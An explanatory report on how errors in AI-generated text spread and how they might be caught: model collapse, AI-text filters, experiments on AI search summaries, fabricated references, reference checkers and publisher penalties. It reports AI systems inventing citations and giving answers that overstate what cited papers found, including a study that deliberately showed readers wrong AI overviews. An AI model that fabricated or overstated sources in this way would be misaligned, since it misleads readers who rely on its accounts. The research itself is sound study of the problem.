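The spread also tends to shrink. Each new estimate multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel out. A 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With 100 patients per batch, the variance typically shrinks by about 1% each time. The standard deviation falls from 2 hours to about 1.2 hours after 100 batches and to less than a minute after 1,000. By then the model gives nearly every imaginary patient the same duration, which is probably wrong.

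The result is very different if each model learns from all the batches so far. The batch numbered t then makes up only 1/t of the data, so its random error moves the average only 1/t as far. If the spread stays the same, the variance of the average is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π² ÷ 6, or about 1.64. In the example, the typical error stays below about 15 minutes no matter how many batches follow, even though data from real patients becomes a tiny fraction of the total.

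*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises a proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. The error grows in proportion to the number of training rounds when new synthetic data replaces the old, but stays below a fixed limit when the new data is added to the old.

*Context Collapse* (2026) refines this result by showing that accumulating data prevents collapse with probability one, not just on average. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) finds that, in a related setting, the error eventually rises towards a limit of at most about 2.6 times its starting value, so a bounded error can still be noticeably larger than the original one.

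Other replies question how realistic the two cases are. A developer is unlikely to delete the old web, but may train on only a sample of the available data. In simulations of that case, the error seems to level off, but when *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) appeared, nobody had proved that it must. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* adds that keeping old data isn't enough if an earlier selection step discards information the model needs.

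According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model that receives some natural data can still collapse if it also learns from models that train on each other's output. This setup is closer to the web, where text from many companies' models mixes.

These results measure how far a whole distribution moves from the truth, not whether one false claim survives. They also assume that the first batch represents the truth apart from random error. If a clerk had recorded one of the 100 real patients as having 60 hours of relief instead of 6, the first average would be about half an hour too high. Keeping the old data would preserve that mistake, because every later batch would centre on the inflated figure.

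Model collapse can also delete errors. If one page in 100 makes a certain claim, and a model writes 100 new pages that each have a 1% chance of making it, there is a 37% chance that none of them will (0.99 to the power of 100). That chance is the same whether the claim is the erroneous "the drug eases pain" or a correct reference to the 40 hospital patients. To find out whether an error survives, researchers have to follow that claim through successive models, with search switched off.

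### What filters remove and what they miss

A developer could exclude nearly all machine-written text by date, for example by using only crawls from before ChatGPT's release. But that would also exclude all later research and corrections, while keeping older human errors such as the misquoted letter about opioids. Filtering individual pages by date is harder. Pew Research Center found a publication date in only 10% to 15% of pages, so a developer would have to discard most of the web or let undated pages through.

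Filtering pages by source is better at removing machine-written text than at removing errors. In August 2026, an estimated 6% of pages on .edu and .gov domains contained machine-written text, compared with 29.5% on .com. The share was 11.6% on sites that many other important sites link to. But excluding every .com page would remove about 705 human-written pages for every 295 with machine-written text. In the Pew samples from early 2026, .edu and .gov pages made up less than 5% of all pages on .com, .org, .edu and .gov combined. Trusted sources can also contain errors, as did the journal articles that misquoted the opioid letter.

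In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained on web pages with high quality scores averaged 11.82, compared with 8.83 for one trained on low-scoring pages. But the low-scoring pages also contained useful material. When they replaced half of the high-scoring text with rewrites of low-scoring pages, the average rose to 12.99. A quality filter can therefore discard an awkwardly written but accurate account of the study and keep a polished post that says "the drug eases pain".

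AI-text detection has a different cost. The error rates in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* allow a rough calculation of what Open Pangram would do to 1,000 pages:

| Pages | English only | English and another language |
|---|---|---|
| Containing machine-written text | 328 | 202 |
| Of these, correctly removed | 238 | 146 |
| Of these, missed | 90 | 56 |
| Human-written but removed | 30 | 227 |

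On bilingual pages, the filter would remove more human writing than machine writing. The calculation assumes that the detector catches 72.5% of machine-written text, its rate for fully machine-written English in test sets, and that it raises false alarms as often on current pages as on pages from before 2022. Those false alarms seem to come partly from website templates, so better text extraction might reduce them.

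A commercial detector from the same company raised far fewer false alarms, flagging only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But the company charges by the word, and the researchers could not afford to run it on their full sample of about 5 million pages, which is a tiny fraction of a single crawl. Developers who train on rewritten pages would also have to exempt their own machine-written text from filtering.

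Even a perfect detector would sort pages by who wrote them, not by whether they match their sources.

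## Measuring what readers come to believe

An error that gets past filters and rankings misleads people only if they believe it. Researchers can count how many people see a faulty summary, open its sources, believe it and repeat it, and these four numbers can differ widely. For example, if a search engine shows the faulty summary "The drug eases pain" to 1,000 people with sore backs, far fewer may open its sources, believe it or repeat it.

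| Quantity | How researchers measure it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Browsing records | 1,000 people |
| Opening a source | Clicks | 90 people |
| Believing | A test of people who saw the summary and of similar people who didn't | 600 think the drug would help them, compared with 450 of 1,000 who saw no summary |
| Repeating | What people later write or tell others | 20 people |

In this example, about 450 of the 600 believers would have believed in the drug anyway, perhaps because of an advert or a friend, so the summary added about 150. The number of people exposed, here 1,000, is therefore only an upper limit on how many the summary can mislead directly. To estimate the effect on belief, researchers need a comparison group, ideally chosen at random.

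### Clicks with and without a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 US adults who let the centre track their browsing. In March 2025, 58% of them made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

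These figures don't show that the summaries caused the difference, because Google produces summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. A summary appeared for 53% of searches with at least ten words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who types a full question may need only a sentence. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which ones produced summaries, and the results may have changed by then.

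A field experiment avoids these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had 1,065 people in the US install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid AI Overviews for 374 of them, chosen at random, and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest used Google's AI Mode.

When a search triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension hid it. People clicked no ordinary results in 72% of these searches when the overview was shown and 54% when it was hidden. When a search triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later reported a 39.8% drop in clicks and found that links inside overviews received only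 about 8% of all clicks.

### What a click reveals about reading

Clicks are related to the source-reading rate, R, but don't measure it. A click may lead to a blog post that repeats the error, and the reader may leave before reaching the relevant paragraph. Someone who doesn't click may have already read the study. R also concerns people who restate a claim, such as bloggers, who may check sources more often than people searching for personal reasons.

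The fall in clicks could still matter. If overviews reduced writers' use of the original as much as they reduced clicks, R would fall from 20% to about 12%, and the long-run share of faulty restatements in the copying model would rise from 38% to 50%.

Agarwal and Sen found that people who clicked through to sites stayed about as long with overviews as without them. If the overviews had removed mainly brief, careless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average. Participants also rated information about equally easy to find in both groups. Agarwal and Sen did not test what participants had learned.

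### Experiments with wrong and one-sided summaries

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested what people believe after seeing a wrong overview. They gave each of 261 adults a search page and one of three health questions: whether antioxidants help with female infertility, whether melatonin helps with jet lag, or whether traction helps with low back pain. According to systematic reviews, only melatonin works.

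One group saw ordinary links. A second group also saw an overview from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer. The third group saw the incorrect overview and could chat with a "copilot", a program that coached them in judging sources but did not answer the question.

| What people saw | People | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
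| Links only | 88 | 85.2% | 65.9% | 5.33 |
| Links and a wrong overview | 81 | 64.2% | 43.2% | 5.27 |
| Links, a wrong overview and the copilot | 92 | 42.4% | 52.2% | 5.08 |

The wrong overview lowered the share of correct answers by about 23 percentage points but barely lowered people's confidence. The copilot did not clearly solve the problem. People chatted with it for about three minutes on average, and fewer than half of them then opened a result.

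Across all three groups, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. This doesn't prove that opening pages helped. Careful people may both click more and answer better, and the group that clicked most was also the one that saw no false overview.

Real overviews seldom reverse the answer so completely. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested one-sided emphasis, which is closer to a misleading omission. The study showed 2,004 people mock search results pages about four debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary that emphasised benefits, one that emphasised harms, or no summary.

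Both kinds of summary moved people's attitudes in the expected direction, by 0.25 standard deviations for the benefits summaries and 0.27 for the harms summaries. A shift of 0.25 means that a typical reader of a benefits summary would have a more favourable attitude than about 60% of people who saw no summary. The harms summaries also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations each, while the benefits summaries had no clear effect on either. However, a change in attitude doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

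Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to distrust a misleading chatbot only when they were told the correct answers. Participants discussed difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. Some had a chatbot that was always right, and others had one that was always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and Jones and colleagues consider the two equally persuasive.

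A person who reads "the drug eases pain" rarely gets such prompt feedback. But Jones and colleagues also found that conversations persuaded people much more than simply stating the answer did, so a short summary may have less influence than these figures suggest.

### Visible sources and warnings

Links can make a summary more convincing even if they lead nowhere. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment in which 4,927 US adults read search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references to AI answers made people trust them more and more willing to share them with a friend. The increase was the same whether the references were valid, broken or invented. People clicked more and spent longer on answers with references, but evidently didn't check them well enough to notice the bad ones.

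Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how certain the model was. Orange marks for low certainty reduced trust and willingness to share. Mixing them with green marks for high certainty also reduced both, but by less. People who saw the highlighting clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so the highlighting made them more doubtful but no more likely to check. Explaining how AI search works had no effect on average.

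Willingness to share is also the closest these experiments come to measuring whether readers repeat an answer to others. Li and Aral cite evidence that people's stated willingness to share matches what they share online. But explaining an answer to someone else can add new errors that forwarding it word for word would not.

General warnings may work better against deliberate persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), randomly chosen participants saw a warning before talking to a model set up to change their views, and the warning gave them some protection. A test of warnings on summaries should include accurate claims as well as false ones, because people who become suspicious of everything will also reject correct information.

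### How people read "statins reduce cardiovascular events"

An overly broad sentence misleads people only if they apply it too widely. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" doesn't specify whether the effect applies to all patients, most or some. *Generics in science communication*, by Peters, Chin-Yee and three colleagues, examined how people interpret unquantified claims like this one.

Researchers asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees to rate 18 research conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as an unquantified present-tense claim, a past-tense claim, or a claim with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how credible the conclusion was and how widely it applied, on a five-point scale from only the people studied to all people. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.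 The table shows each group's average difference from laypeople, in points, for the unquantified claims.

| Group | How widely the claim applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A medical researcher who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may expect readers to assume limits on that claim that laypeople don't assume. The models' ratings may help explain why machine summaries contain so many unquantified sentences like this one, though the ratings aren't beliefs. When asked how best to report a finding, ChatGPT-5 chose the unquantified form in 52% of its responses, while 6% of people did.

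On average, readers rated a claim 0.36 points lower for how widely it applied when it was written in the past tense. The drop was smaller for laypeople than for psychologists or biomedical researchers. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (2025) found no difference between present-tense and past-tense health headlines, although headlines with the word "some" seemed slightly narrower.

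A summary that only changes "eased" to "eases" may therefore mislead few lay readers, although Peters and Chin-Yee counted this change as overgeneralisation. Leaving out the group studied, such as the 40 hospital patients, is probably more harmful, but neither study of readers tested its effect.

### Would people be better informed without the summary?

Someone who skips an AI summary may glance at a few headlines or trust a forum post instead of reading the study. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, about a third of people who saw only links answered wrongly. Search results that answered only "yes" were about twice as common as those that answered only "no". Of the first clicks on either kind, 97% went to a "yes" result, although "no" was correct for two of the three treatments. A summary with some errors could leave people better informed than a page of results like that.

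Trials of chatbots give this argument some support. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which as many as 13% of eligible UK voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the 2024 election. The researchers also randomly assigned 1,147 UK residents to look into topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by similar amounts, and the chatbot users finished slightly sooner.

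In the researchers' statistical model of the trial, looking into a topic improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26. Using a chatbot added 0.02, with an uncertainty range from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any effect within 0.05 of zero as negligible. The range extends past that limit in both directions, so the trial does not prove the two methods equally good. Either could have a small advantage.

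Other experiments also found little difference between chatbots and search engines. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, report that Americans learned more about crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT than with no help, but about as much as with Google. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), people who explored a debated topic with a chatbot named 2.77 new arguments on average, compared with 2.58 for those who used a search engine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

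These experiments are closer to everyday use than one that shows people an overview designed to be wrong. But a conversation with a chatbot differs from a short summary, and the search engine used for comparison may show its own AI summaries. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) used a search page built to leave out Google's AI Overviews.

The figures from Bink and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how accurate overviews must be to do more good than harm. Let p be the share of overviews that give the right answer, and a the share of people who answer correctly after seeing a right one. Overviews help on average if

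p × a + (1 − p) × 43.2% > 65.9%

None of the groups saw a correct overview, so a is unknown. If a is 85%, overviews help if more than about 54% of them are right. If a is 70%, more than about 85% of them must be right. Google's score of 91% on Oumi's trivia questions would be high enough in both cases, but its accuracy on health questions like these may be lower. A yes-or-no test would also not detect the mistake of someone who correctly answers that the drug eased pain in the study but wrongly expects it to help a sore back at home.

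A better experiment would randomly divide people into three groups and give everyone the same list of questions to look up. One group would see Google's overviews as they are, another would see the same overviews after experts had corrected the errors, and the third would see none. Everyone would then answer questions about the facts and about whom each finding applies to, and write a short explanation for a friend.

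Comparing the first and third groups would show whether overviews leave people better informed overall. Comparing the first and second would show how much harm the errors do, and the explanations would show how often people pass them on. So far, Agarwal and Sen have compared real overviews with no overviews, but they measured only clicks and satisfaction. Bink and colleagues tested knowledge but showed people only wrong overviews.

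## Checking references and claims before they are copied

Few readers compare a summary with its source, so the best time to catch an error is before the summary is published. The easiest check is whether a cited work exists, because software can look up a title in seconds. But a person or a model has to read the study to judge whether it supports a claim such as "the drug eases pain".

### Counting references to works that don't exist

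For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science) and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Software compared each reference's title with two large databases of academic work. A language model then set aside references to websites and other non-academic sources, and the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

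A title without a match may still be real, because software misreads some references and no database is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated the overall share of fabricated references without labeling individual ones as fabricated. They treated the unmatched share before 2023 as the normal rate of failed matches and counted only the later excess over that rate as fabricated. If 1% of titles had failed to match in 2022 and 1.3% in 2025, they would have put the fabricated share in 2025 at 0.3%.

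By August 2025, the excess of unmatched references was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Assuming the trend continued to December, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. Most of the increase came from papers with only a small share of unmatched references, so a few very bad papers can't explain it.

The estimate assumes that nothing else has made references harder to match since 2022. Language models are the most likely cause, because arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had higher rates of unmatched references.

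Existing checks caught only a minority of the fabricated references. The rate of fabricated references in papers that arXiv's moderators rejected was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But the moderators weren't checking reference lists systematically, and an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through. Zhao and colleagues also traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after journal review.

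A check before publication can lower the new-error rate, M, by catching an author's own mistakes, and raise the repair rate, c, by catching mistakes the author copied. In the copying model, even a weak check that corrects one in five faulty restatements of each kind would cut the long-run faulty share from 38% to about 20%.

### How a fabricated reference gets its own search entry

Google Scholar lists some works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. If an author cites an article that doesn't exist, the article can therefore get an entry with a title and named authors. Another author who looks it up may take the entry as proof that the article is real.

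For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. One paper cited "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly from a 2024 conference. That conference had published no such paper, but Google Scholar had an entry for it, and at least one other paper cited it. An author who found the reference through Google Scholar could have cited it without using a language model.

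Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references had increased steeply since 2024. Their method probably missed some, because it accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. The more often authors copy a fabricated reference, the more likely it is to pass a test like this. It is safer to check that the work itself appears on the publisher's page or in the conference's archive.

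### Why two audits reached very different totals

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, The Lancet, 2026) reported a much smaller number, although its audit also covered about 2.5 million papers.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Three preprint servers and PubMed Central | Open-access papers in PubMed Central |
| References checked | 111 million | 97.1 million |
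| What they counted | Unmatched titles above the level before 2023 | Individual references that they could not find in any of four databases |
| Period of the total | 2025 | January 2023 to mid-February 2026 |
| Fabricated references | 146,932 (estimate) | 4,046 |

The wider range of papers explains only part of the gap. For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. The Lancet audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in late 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate was roughly 0.013% of references, or a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate.

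The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that belongs to a real article in the PubMed index. An invented article has no such number, so the audit could include it only if its reference carried another article's number. A reader's comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers or PubMed Central add many of these numbers by loosely matching titles. The audit left out the 23% of references without a number. Most of these were to books, websites and other works outside PubMed, but they could also include many to invented articles.

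Topaz and colleagues also required stronger evidence for each case. In a test on 500 entries, 91% of the references their system called fabricated really were. They did not estimate how many it missed, so their total is close to a minimum. The larger estimate could be too high if authors have started citing more works that databases don't cover.

The Lancet audit shows the trend better because it applied the same method throughout. The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 by early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) adds that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Because so many authors rely on reviews, errors in them can spread especially far, as the amyloid network showed.

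In its news coverage, Retraction Watch misprinted the total as 4,406 instead of 4,046. If later texts repeat the wrong number, that could be a sign of copying.

### Reference checkers and false alarms

Authors and editors can run software that looks up every reference in a paper. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 hand-checked references. Of these, 33 had a problem, such as an invented title, the wrong authors or a dead identifier.

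| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools missed almost no fabricated references, but they flagged about half of the sound ones, which is a serious problem when fabrications are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 27 in every 10,000 references in PubMed Central are fabricated. If an editor ran RefChecker on 10,000 references with that share of fabrications, the rates in the table imply that it would find 26 of the 27 but also flag about 5,000 sound references. The 104 references came from only three documents, so the false-alarm rate could be quite different in other papers.

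Many false alarms in reference checks come from misread PDFs and gaps in databases, and some come from errors in publishers' records. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined 828 references in computing education papers whose listed authors didn't seem to match the cited work. Of these, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's data.

One remedy is to look for several unmatched references in the same paper. Manual checks by Sakai and colleagues confirmed a non-existent work in only about 5% of papers with exactly one unmatched reference, but in 77% of papers with four or more. An editor could start with the latter group, but stopping there would miss most of the affected papers, because two-thirds of them had only one or two unmatched references.

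Software can also help check references. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a tool that tests whether a cited work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly, as the benchmark *CiteAudit* (2026) also does. The tool retrieves the publication's record, and a language model then compares the reference with it. This was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the best method that asked a model directly.

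Writers can avoid many of these errors by switching search tools. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, returned invented references. The academic search tools that Tay tested almost never invented references, so using one lowers M for this kind of error.

A reference checker lowers M and raises c, but it doesn't raise the source-reading rate, R, because an author can confirm that a paper exists without opening it. If a blogger writes "the drug eases pain" and links to the real study of 40 hospital patients, the link passes every test in the table.

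### Checking whether a real source supports the claim

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested how well six AI systems describe earlier research when a user asks whether anyone has already studied a question. Forty of the questions came from papers that a conference had just accepted. The papers appeared after the models were trained, and Zyskind excluded them from the search results, so the correct answer to these forty was no.

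When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly classified 98% of the questions as unstudied. Only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear, although they drew on the same papers. The gap between the two percentages was smaller for the other five systems, ranging from 30 to 62 percentage points.

In one case, GPT-6-Sol was asked whether a model could use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict which personal information they would share. Its ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially", although its separate judgment was no. The paper it relied on tested other privacy settings and used a much longer history of each person's decisions.

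Ordinary answers often exaggerated in this way. Of their 43 claims that a cited paper had answered the question or come close, 34 were wrong. The systems rejected 31 of those 34 when they checked the papers separately. In a larger test, Zyskind altered questions that published papers had answered. Three of the systems rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims about cited papers (87%) and kept 230 of 245 correct ones (94%).

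Zyskind then rebuilt the answers from a fixed template that gives the system's yes-or-no judgment first and then uses the separate checks to explain what the closest paper leaves unanswered. With this template, 95% of GPT-6-Astra's answers plainly stated that the question was open. This result isn't due to the checks alone, because the template repeats a judgment that was already right 98% of the time. If that judgment is wrong, the rebuilt answer is wrong too.

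Telling the systems to put their judgment first helped much less than the template did. When all six read the same papers, the instruction raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%, compared with 92% for the template. The sentences after the judgment still made the question sound partly answered.

The checks worked better with complete papers. In another version of the test, GPT-6-Astra gave plain answers to 62% of the questions when it checked only abstracts and to 92% when it checked full texts. An abstract is a summary, so a checker who reads only the abstract can't see what it leaves out.

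These results are encouraging for summaries, but the systems were doing a different task, judging whether a paper answered a question, and most of the questions were about machine learning. GPT-6-Astra also labeled which claims were wrong, so the test could miss mistakes that all the models share. Anyone checking "the drug eases pain" would need to look specifically at who was in the study.

M falls when a system checks its answer against the source before showing it, and c rises when a blogger runs the same check on someone else's summary. R also rises if the check makes the writer or system work from the original.

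### How accurate are miscitation detectors?

A miscitation detector compares a claim with the work cited for it. The automated judge in Northwestern University's audit of health answers recognised 90.9% of unsupported statements but wrongly failed 23.9% of supported ones. Applying both sets of error rates to 1,000 citations shows why false alarms matter. If 170 of the citations are wrong, close to the rate in medical journals, the results would be as follows:

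| Check | Wrong citations flagged (of 170) | Sound citations flagged (of 830) |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern's automated judge | 155 | 198 |
| Separate paper checks in Zyskind | 148 | 51 |

More than half of the citations flagged by the Northwestern judge would be sound, while about three in four of those flagged by the separate paper checks would be wrong. The two tests used different kinds of claims, so the comparison doesn't prove that one method is better. With either method, a person would still need to review the flagged citations.

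Some false alarms occur because a sentence makes several claims but cites a source for only some of them. For instance, a blogger might write, "Back pain costs employers billions, but a new drug eases pain", and cite a study for the second half only. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a detector that first rewrites the sentence to isolate the claim the citation should support. It then looks for evidence in the cited paper and judges whether the paper supports the claim.

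A detector that reads only the cited page also misses errors that the page copied from elsewhere. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) proposes following citations from paper to paper and checking the claim along the way. This could raise c for these copied errors. It would be harder on the open web, where many pages don't cite their sources.

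Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch in May 2026 that researchers were "far from being able to even detect" citations that AI had made inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zyskind's results suggest that this is now too pessimistic for overstated claims if the checker can read the full text. Paywalled papers therefore remain a problem.

### What labels and watermarks can tell a reader

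A label is a notice, or a hidden tag in a page's code, that identifies text as machine-written. A watermark is a pattern in the text itself. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next words into halves at each step, and the model picks words from the favoured half slightly more often. Anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

An ordinary 400-word text would contain about 200 words from the half of the vocabulary that the watermark favours, with a standard deviation of 10. If the watermark raises the share to 60%, the count is 240, which is four standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one in 20,000 ordinary texts would have a count that high. In a 25-word summary, 60% is only 15 words, and about one ordinary text in five would reach that number. "The drug eases pain" is far too short to test, and rewording or translating a longer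 text can erase the pattern.

Readers can use a label or watermark to see that a model probably wrote a text, and crawlers can use it to leave the page out of a training corpus. Neither shows whether a claim is true or matches its source. If a blogger retypes a faulty sentence, the error is copied, possibly without the mark. Badalova and Mayr similarly point out that AI-text detectors can't show whether a reference exists.

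A label or watermark doesn't change M. A label could raise R or c if it prompts people to open the source, but the evidence for this is weak. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting the model's level of certainty made people more doubtful but didn't make them check more. This highlighting differs from a label for machine-written text, so the effect of labels on copying still needs a direct test.

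Labels about accuracy would be more useful. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues recommend that indexing services attach a warning to the record of any paper with fabricated references. Readers would then see the problem before copying from the paper, which would raise c.

### Penalties for authors

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked output from a language model. The evidence can be an invented reference or a leftover note from the model, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper" (FlowingData, 2026).

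arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints, according to CERN Courier (2026). It typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to have their names on the paper. After the year is over, some authors must have their work peer-reviewed before arXiv will accept it, typically for three papers.

The ban is difficult to enforce at this scale. Research integrity experts welcomed it but warned that it might be impossible to police, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. From October, arXiv limited each author to two papers a month, partly to protect its volunteer moderators. It still received 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's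 *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

According to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, arXiv's nearly 300 moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland warned that co-authors could get around the limit by taking turns to submit. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review company, argued that rejected papers will go to other sites. If so, a rejection protects arXiv's readers but doesn't remove the error from the web.

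Journals disagree about how to handle published papers that contain fabricated references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former medical journal editors, want journals to retract any such paper. They think this might make authors check more carefully. Retraction Watch reports that Topaz prefers a correction when one or two fabricated references are incidental to the findings. In the audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two.

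*Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues that an invented citation can be misconduct under US federal rules when citations are used as data. For example, in a review that counts published studies, each invented study adds a false data point.

Publishers have rarely acted on fabricated references in published papers. When the Lancet audit ended in February 2026, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction, retraction or other response, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends back submissions with doubtful references and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion.

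Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found non-existent works in the reference lists of more than 100 accepted papers. The organisers also issued a statement on rejecting such papers without full review. This case shows that a final check can find errors that reviewers miss, but it doesn't show that the threat of rejection deters authors. Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties, partly because authors may have copied a false entry from a database in good faith. They would rather give authors tools to check references before submitting.

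There is no good evidence yet that penalties reduce the number of fabricated references. The data in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* end in August 2025 and the data in the Lancet audit end in February 2026, both before arXiv announced its ban. Researchers could now repeat the count for arXiv before and after May 2026 and compare the change with the change on a preprint server that introduced no such penalty.

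If penalties work, they should lower M and raise c for fabricated references, because authors will check the references a model suggests and those they copy. They would raise R only if authors also read the papers. An author who fears a ban has a strong reason to confirm that the study of 40 hospital patients exists, but much less reason to check whether it supports "the drug eases pain", because an overgeneralisation rarely proves that a model wrote the sentence.

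## Correcting an error after it has spread

Suppose the blogger notices the mistake and changes "The drug eases pain" to "The drug eased pain in 40 hospital patients". This corrects the post, but other sites may have copied the old sentence, a search engine may still hold an old copy of the page, a language model may have learned the claim in training, and some readers will remember it. The other sites' owners, the search company and the model's developer each have to make their own corrections, and readers have to hear about the correction.

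There is little direct evidence on corrections to machine summaries. The closest comparison is retraction, in which a journal declares that readers should no longer rely on a paper it published. A retraction withdraws the original, whereas the study of 40 patients is still sound and anyone can go back to it. But journals publish retraction notices, and Retraction Watch collects them in a machine-readable database. A corrected blog post usually has neither a notice nor a database entry, so most corrections on the web are probably harder to notice than a retraction.

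### How far citations fall after a retraction

*Self-correction in science* (Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl, 2022) compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with a similar number of other papers from the same journals and years. Citations to the retracted papers fell 60%, from 4.85 per year before retraction to 1.93 afterwards. Over the same period, citations to the other papers rose from 3.88 to 4.73 per year. If citations to the retracted papers had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about 5.9 per year, so retraction removed roughly two-thirds of the expected citations.

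Some retractions seem to have no effect on citations. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes an analysis of 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals had retracted 23 of them and attached milder notices to 79, and the analysis found little sign that either step reduced citations. The notices came an average of five years after publication, about when citations to such papers were peaking anyway.

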